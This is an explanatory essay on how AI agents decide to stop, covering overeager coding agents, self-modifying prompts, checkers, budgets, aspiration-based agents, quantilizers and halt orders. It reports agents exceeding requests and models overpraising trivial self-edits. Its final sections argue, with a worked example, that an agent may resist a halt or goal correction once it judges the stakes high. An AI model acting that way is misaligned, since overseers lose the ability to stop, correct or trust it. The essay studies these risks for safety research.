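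Other agents do things that nobody asked for. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) took 100 real coding sessions and had an AI take over as the user partway through. It scored how far three recent models went beyond what the user wanted, from 1 to 10. The averages were low, between 1.38 and 1.53, and about 70% of the sessions got the lowest score. But when the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow, Kimi K3 treated them as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest model.

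Telling an AI agent exactly what it is allowed to do helps keep it within its task. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), the coding agent Claude Code went beyond its task in 17.1% of scenarios without such a statement and in none of the same scenarios with one. A waterworks system that overstepped in this way might dig up the pipes when an operator had only asked why the pressure was low in the north.

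These studies show that agents often misjudge whether they have finished, and that small changes in the setting can alter their judgement. None of them isolates how capability affects when an agent stops.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In those tests, people had set the goal. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let models decide what would be good enough. Each model began with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before a conversation. It drafted a new prompt, tested it by talking to a copy of itself, and then adopted the draft, rejected it or declared itself finished. If the model didn't stop on its own, the run normally ended after 20 adopted versions.

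Stroganov gave six models three instructions. One assigned no goal, one told the model to make itself happier, and one told it to make itself better. Each model had three runs with each instruction, for 54 runs in all. The table shows how many times the models declared themselves finished.

| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
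| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% |
| All models | 83% | 50% | 39% | 57% |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depended more on the model than on the instruction. This is true of the two Claude models, which always stopped. But the other four stopped in 9 of 12 runs with no goal, 3 of 12 when told to become happier, and 1 of 12 when told to become better. An open-ended goal made these four much less likely to stop, even though all three instructions said that stopping was acceptable.

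Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run by hand past the limit of 20 versions to see whether the model would stop on its own. By version 101, it still hadn't declared itself finished. After some early growth, its prompt mostly stayed between 200 and 300 words while the wording kept changing. Between versions 49 and 50, the model kept the same eight sections and replaced words such as "Innovative" with "Pioneering", but described the result as a "remarkable evolution".

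Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 71.6% of its drafts, while GPT-4o rejected 3.6%. Claude also held about 14 test conversations for each version, compared with fewer than three for GPT-4o. Claude stopped sooner because few of its ideas for further changes passed its more demanding test.

To test whether the edits in the "better" runs had helped, Stroganov had models answer the same question under an old prompt and its replacement. A judge then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. A choice counted only if the judge repeated it with the answers in the opposite order. The audit left out Gemini 3 Pro, which was no longer available.

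| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the Claude models' gains came from their first edit. Their few later edits split evenly between better, worse and no reliable difference, so the models probably lost little by stopping early. GPT-4o's edits made no difference that the judge could detect, and GPT-5.1's edits more often made its answers worse. Even the first edit was a doubtful improvement, since prompts the models wrote for themselves beat no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

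In each comparison, the model that wrote the prompts was also the judge, so the audit shows whether a model prefers its new answers, not necessarily whether they are better. The models' own tests were also weak. In 631 notes about their edits and tests, no model considered that an apparent improvement might be due to chance, or repeated a test to find out.

The study can't show whether a standard rises with capability, because each model changed only its instructions while its underlying abilities stayed the same. The models date from 2024 and 2025. With three runs per instruction, one different result would change a model's rate for that instruction by 33 percentage points. GPT-5.1 did stop more often than the older GPT-4o, the opposite of what we would expect if standards rose with capability, but the two models differ in far more than capability. Claude helped write the manuscript, which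 Stroganov acknowledges as a possible source of bias.

A model that stops reliably now might have successors that do not. According to *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, AI companies have already retrained models that seemed lazy so that they would push harder. Such retraining raises the models' standards because customers want more work from them, and developers could choose differently.

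### Tests that the agent does not control

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) warns that an agent may mistake its own analyses and self-checks for progress. A second AI that reads only the conversation may make the same mistake, because it can't see what has happened outside it. If the waterworks system writes ten reports about a faulty valve, only an inspection will show whether it has fixed the valve.

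In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) tested a separate checker that lets an agent finish only if it can support every required part of its answer. People list those parts in advance. For each one, the agent must cite the record of a successful tool call that covers the right subject and period. The checker then repeats any calculation to confirm the result, and makes the agent continue if any check fails. If the waterworks system reported an average chlorine level for March, the checker would find the March readings and recalculate the average.

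In 66 runs that began with some of the evidence missing, agents with the checker never stopped without support. Agents under an existing controller with looser rules stopped without support in 40 of 66. Liu also tried a language model as the judge and showed it the full record. It let agents stop without support in 18 runs, and it wrongly made them continue in 21 of another 66 runs where the evidence was already complete. The checker made neither mistake. Agents with the checker completed slightly more tasks than those under the controller but needed nearly twice as many turns.

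This checker would not become stricter or more lenient as the agent became more capable, because it applies the same calculations to whatever the agent submits. But it can enforce only the requirements on its list. If the operators had listed 90 substances, water containing a harmful 91st would pass. When Liu removed the check for missing parts, incomplete answers passed in all 36 cases. The checker also confirms only that the record supports the answer, so it would accept a reading from a broken gauge.

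A more capable agent can find more of these gaps. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that an objective people can write down will always differ somewhat from what they want. Under strong optimisation, that difference can cause a serious failure, and nobody can predict when. A system required to reduce a listed chemical might replace it with an unlisted one that does the same harm. The threshold would be the same, but meeting it would no longer mean the water was safe.

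The operators could add the new chemical to the list. The plant would then face a stricter test as the system's capability grew, but the operators would have raised the standard themselves and could see exactly what they had changed.

### Budgets and deadlines

A budget ends work without anyone having to judge its quality. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists several that agent software already uses, including limits on turns, time, retries and spending. According to Wang and colleagues, the default limit is 5 rounds in Semantic Kernel, 20 steps in the Vercel AI SDK and 500 in OpenHands. They describe such limits as a backstop, because reaching one is no evidence that the agent has finished its task.

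A budget's strength is that it doesn't depend on what the agent considers enough. If the waterworks system decided that 1 in 1,000 was too lax, it would still run out of money on the same day. But greater capability can let it do far more before then. Suppose it has a budget of 9, each round of tests and repairs costs 1, and each round halves the risk. If the cost per round falls to a thousandth, the same budget pays for 9,000 rounds. The budget is then far too large to stop the system near the standard the operators had in mind.

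A limit on time has a similar weakness, because a faster system does more in an hour. Operators could instead limit disruption directly, for example by capping how many streets the system may dig up in a year. Making the system faster or cheaper to run would not raise that cap. The system might still cause disruption that the cap didn't count, such as closing streets without digging them up.

A budget also doesn't change whether the agent thinks its goal is met. A system that thinks its goal is unmet has a reason to ask for more money, or to set up something before the deadline that will continue afterwards. If the budget is too small, the system may stop with a pipe half replaced, so operators should keep part of the budget for making the plant safe and handing over unfinished work.

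### Targets with an upper end

A stopping rule can be part of how an agent plans. SatisfIA, a volunteer research project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that try to meet a target instead of maximising anything. The project calls this target an aspiration, but unlike Simon's aspiration level, it doesn't adjust to the agent's past results. In the simplest version, people choose a single number, and the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal to it. In a more flexible version, people choose an interval, and the expected total must fall inside it.

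Suppose the waterworks system must put an expected total of 9 to 10 million litres into a tank by evening. In the morning it can use a spring, which supplies 4 million litres, or a river, which supplies 12 million if the water is clear and 4 million if it is muddy. The two are equally likely, so the river supplies 8 million on average. In the afternoon, the system can add up to 6 million litres from wells.

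The system first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that each choice allows, which are 4 to 10 million for the spring and 8 to 14 million for the river. Both ranges include the whole target, so the system may choose either source, perhaps the one that disturbs the surroundings less.

If it chooses the spring, it has 4 million litres, so the afternoon's target is 5 to 6 million. If it chooses the river, the afternoon's target is 1 to 2 million whether the water turns out clear or muddy, because an expected 8 million plus 1 to 2 million makes an expected total of 9 to 10 million.

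In a longer task, the system would repeat this at every step. It passes the target from its current situation to an action, and then from the action to whatever situation follows. If no single action fits the target, it can choose randomly between one that gives too little and one that gives too much. With only 4 or 14 million litres available, for example, it could choose 14 million with probability 0.55, for an expected total of

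0.55 × 14 + 0.45 × 4 = 9.5

SatisfIA proves that this method meets the target if the target is achievable and the agent's model gives the right probabilities. Greater capability doesn't change the target. If new pumps could deliver 100 million litres, the system would still aim for 9 to 10 million, whereas a satisficer that only required at least 9 million litres could accept the 100 million.

But the guarantee covers only the average. If the system chooses the river, the tank gets either 13 to 14 million litres or 5 to 6 million, both outside the target. Greater capability can make such mixtures more extreme. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that must return the Earth to its pre-industrial temperature and randomly causes either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that give the right average. Armstrong's agent with an upper limit on its expected utility has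 the same weakness.

To prevent this, the project adds rules for choosing among the plans that meet the target. Simple rules can fail, as in an example where an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest up to six a day. A rule against extreme targets made it harvest the maximum on the first two days. A rule against extreme actions made it do nothing for four days, so it had to harvest the maximum on the last two. Under both rules, the agent looked only one step ahead, so the project is working on rules that account for the whole task.

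A target can also cover several quantities. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. The operators could ask for at least a 99.9% chance of safe water, and also limit how much electricity the system uses and how far it lowers the river. That would limit the effort it puts into checking its work without ever requiring it to make the water less safe. These limits, too, would apply only on average.

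After the task ends, the agent is inactive until someone gives it another. Anything it set up might keep running, though, and SatisfIA leaves aside the problem of an agent that gets others to maximise for it. The project also assumes that people write the decision method and keep it separate from the agent's model of the world. Today's language models learn both together in training, so telling one to aim for 9 to 10 million litres would not provide the same guarantee.

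### Choosing from what people would do

In 2015, AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed another alternative to maximising, called a quantilizer. SatisfIA explains that it starts from a reference distribution, which gives the probability of each action if the agent weren't optimising. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses at random among those in the top fraction, q.

Suppose the reference distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely plans that the town's engineers might propose, and q is 0.1. The system chooses at random among the best 100, so each of those has a 1 in 100 chance instead of 1 in 1,000. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the reference distribution, which here means ten times.

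This offers some protection against mistakes in the utility function. Suppose one of the 1,000 plans would poison the river, but the system wrongly ranks it first. A maximiser would choose it, while the quantilizer would have only a 1% chance of doing so. More generally, if a plan drawn from the reference distribution has an expected harm of c, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most c/q.

The protection weakens if the system makes many choices. If it has a 1% chance of poisoning the river each time, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent choices. If it chose directly from the engineers' plans, the chance would be about 10%. The system could avoid this by ranking plans for the whole period, but SatisfIA points out that there quickly become too many such plans to search.

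If the reference distribution stays the same, greater capability helps the system rank plans but can't add plans that the engineers would never propose. If the reference distribution improves, "the top tenth" becomes a higher standard. Suppose the quality of the plans is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the system accepts anything above 0.9. If its developers then use the accepted plans as the new reference distribution, it accepts only plans above 0.99. After another round the cut-off is 0.999. A plan of quality 0.95 passes in the first round but not in the second, even though q is still a tenth.

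This process also removes the protection. The plan that poisons the river has a probability of 1% in the first round, 10% in the second and 100% in the third, when it is the only plan left and the quantilizer has become a maximiser. Developers could prevent this by always going back to the engineers' original plans. Plans from better engineers might also be safe, provided those engineers were less likely to propose dangerous ones.

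A quantilizer limits how unusual a plan can be, but it has no stopping rule of its own. It would stop at a sensible point only if the engineers' plans stopped there. Even then, if the utility function kept rewarding extra work, the top tenth of those plans would tend to include the ones that went on longest.

### Orders to halt

With an order to halt, people don't have to define "enough" in advance. The operators can look at the plant and decide that the system has done all they want. But they have to notice in time, and a more capable system gives them less time. They may also be relying on the system's own reports, which are often wrong.

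An agent that thinks its goal is unmet also has a reason to prefer that nobody halts it. Let V(continue) be the utility the system expects if it carries on, and V(halt) the utility it expects if the operators stop it. It prefers to continue if

V(continue) > V(halt)

Suppose the system's utility is 1 if the plant meets the standard and 0 if it doesn't. With a risk of 1 in 2,000 and a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, the plant passes whether or not the operators halt the system, so V(continue) and V(halt) are both 1 and the system loses nothing by being halted. Then it learns that the water may contain the chemical that harms infants, which raises the risk to about 1 in 570, above the cut-off. If the system has a 90% chance of fixing the problem and nobody else would fix it, V(continue) is 0.9 and V(halt) is 0. The system now has a strong reason to continue, even though it doesn't value survival for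 its own sake.

Whether it would disobey depends on what else it cares about. Suppose it counts disobeying an order as a loss of 0.1 on the same scale. That was more than enough to make it obey before the discovery, but afterwards the 0.9 at stake outweighs it. A system that obeyed every order while it believed the water was safe might therefore disobey once it stopped believing that, and we could not predict this from its history of obedience.

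Bostrom's paperclip counter would always gain slightly by continuing, because another check raises its chance of success a little. If the waterworks system worked the same way and could reduce a risk of 1 in 2,000 to almost nothing, it would gain at most 0.0005 by continuing. An expected penalty of 0.1 would be enough to make it obey, unless greater capability brought that penalty close to zero, for example by making the operators less likely to notice.

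The operators might try to make a halt worth exactly as much to the system as continuing. After the discovery, they would have to add 0.9 to the value of a halt. But if the system's chance of fixing the problem then fell to 50%, a halt would be worth more than continuing, and the system would have a reason to provoke one. The operators would have to adjust the compensation whenever the system's prospects or its view of the goal changed.

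Maier and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering how AIs are trained. Controls on an AI rule out some of the ways it could score well, so strong optimisation tends to favour systems that avoid those controls. The researchers think nobody can find a safe stopping point in advance, so they want limits on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI, set before it is capable enough to resist. Their argument is theoretical, and it depends on the disputed claim that many different goals would lead capable agents to seek power. Developers could also reward AIs for accepting halts, though Maier and colleagues doubt that developers could do this reliably.

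If a system's standard for "enough" stayed fixed as its capabilities grew, the system would be easier to stop, because it would lose little by stopping once it considered its work finished. A fixed standard would help most if the goal also had an end date. A system that has to keep the water safe forever could meet its standard today and still object to a halt that would leave next year's water unprotected.

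But a stable standard can still be wrong. If the operators had typed 1 in 100 by mistake, the system might stop while the water was still too risky, and an order to halt would not help. They would have to correct the figure and tell the system to start again, and it might resist that to preserve its original goal.
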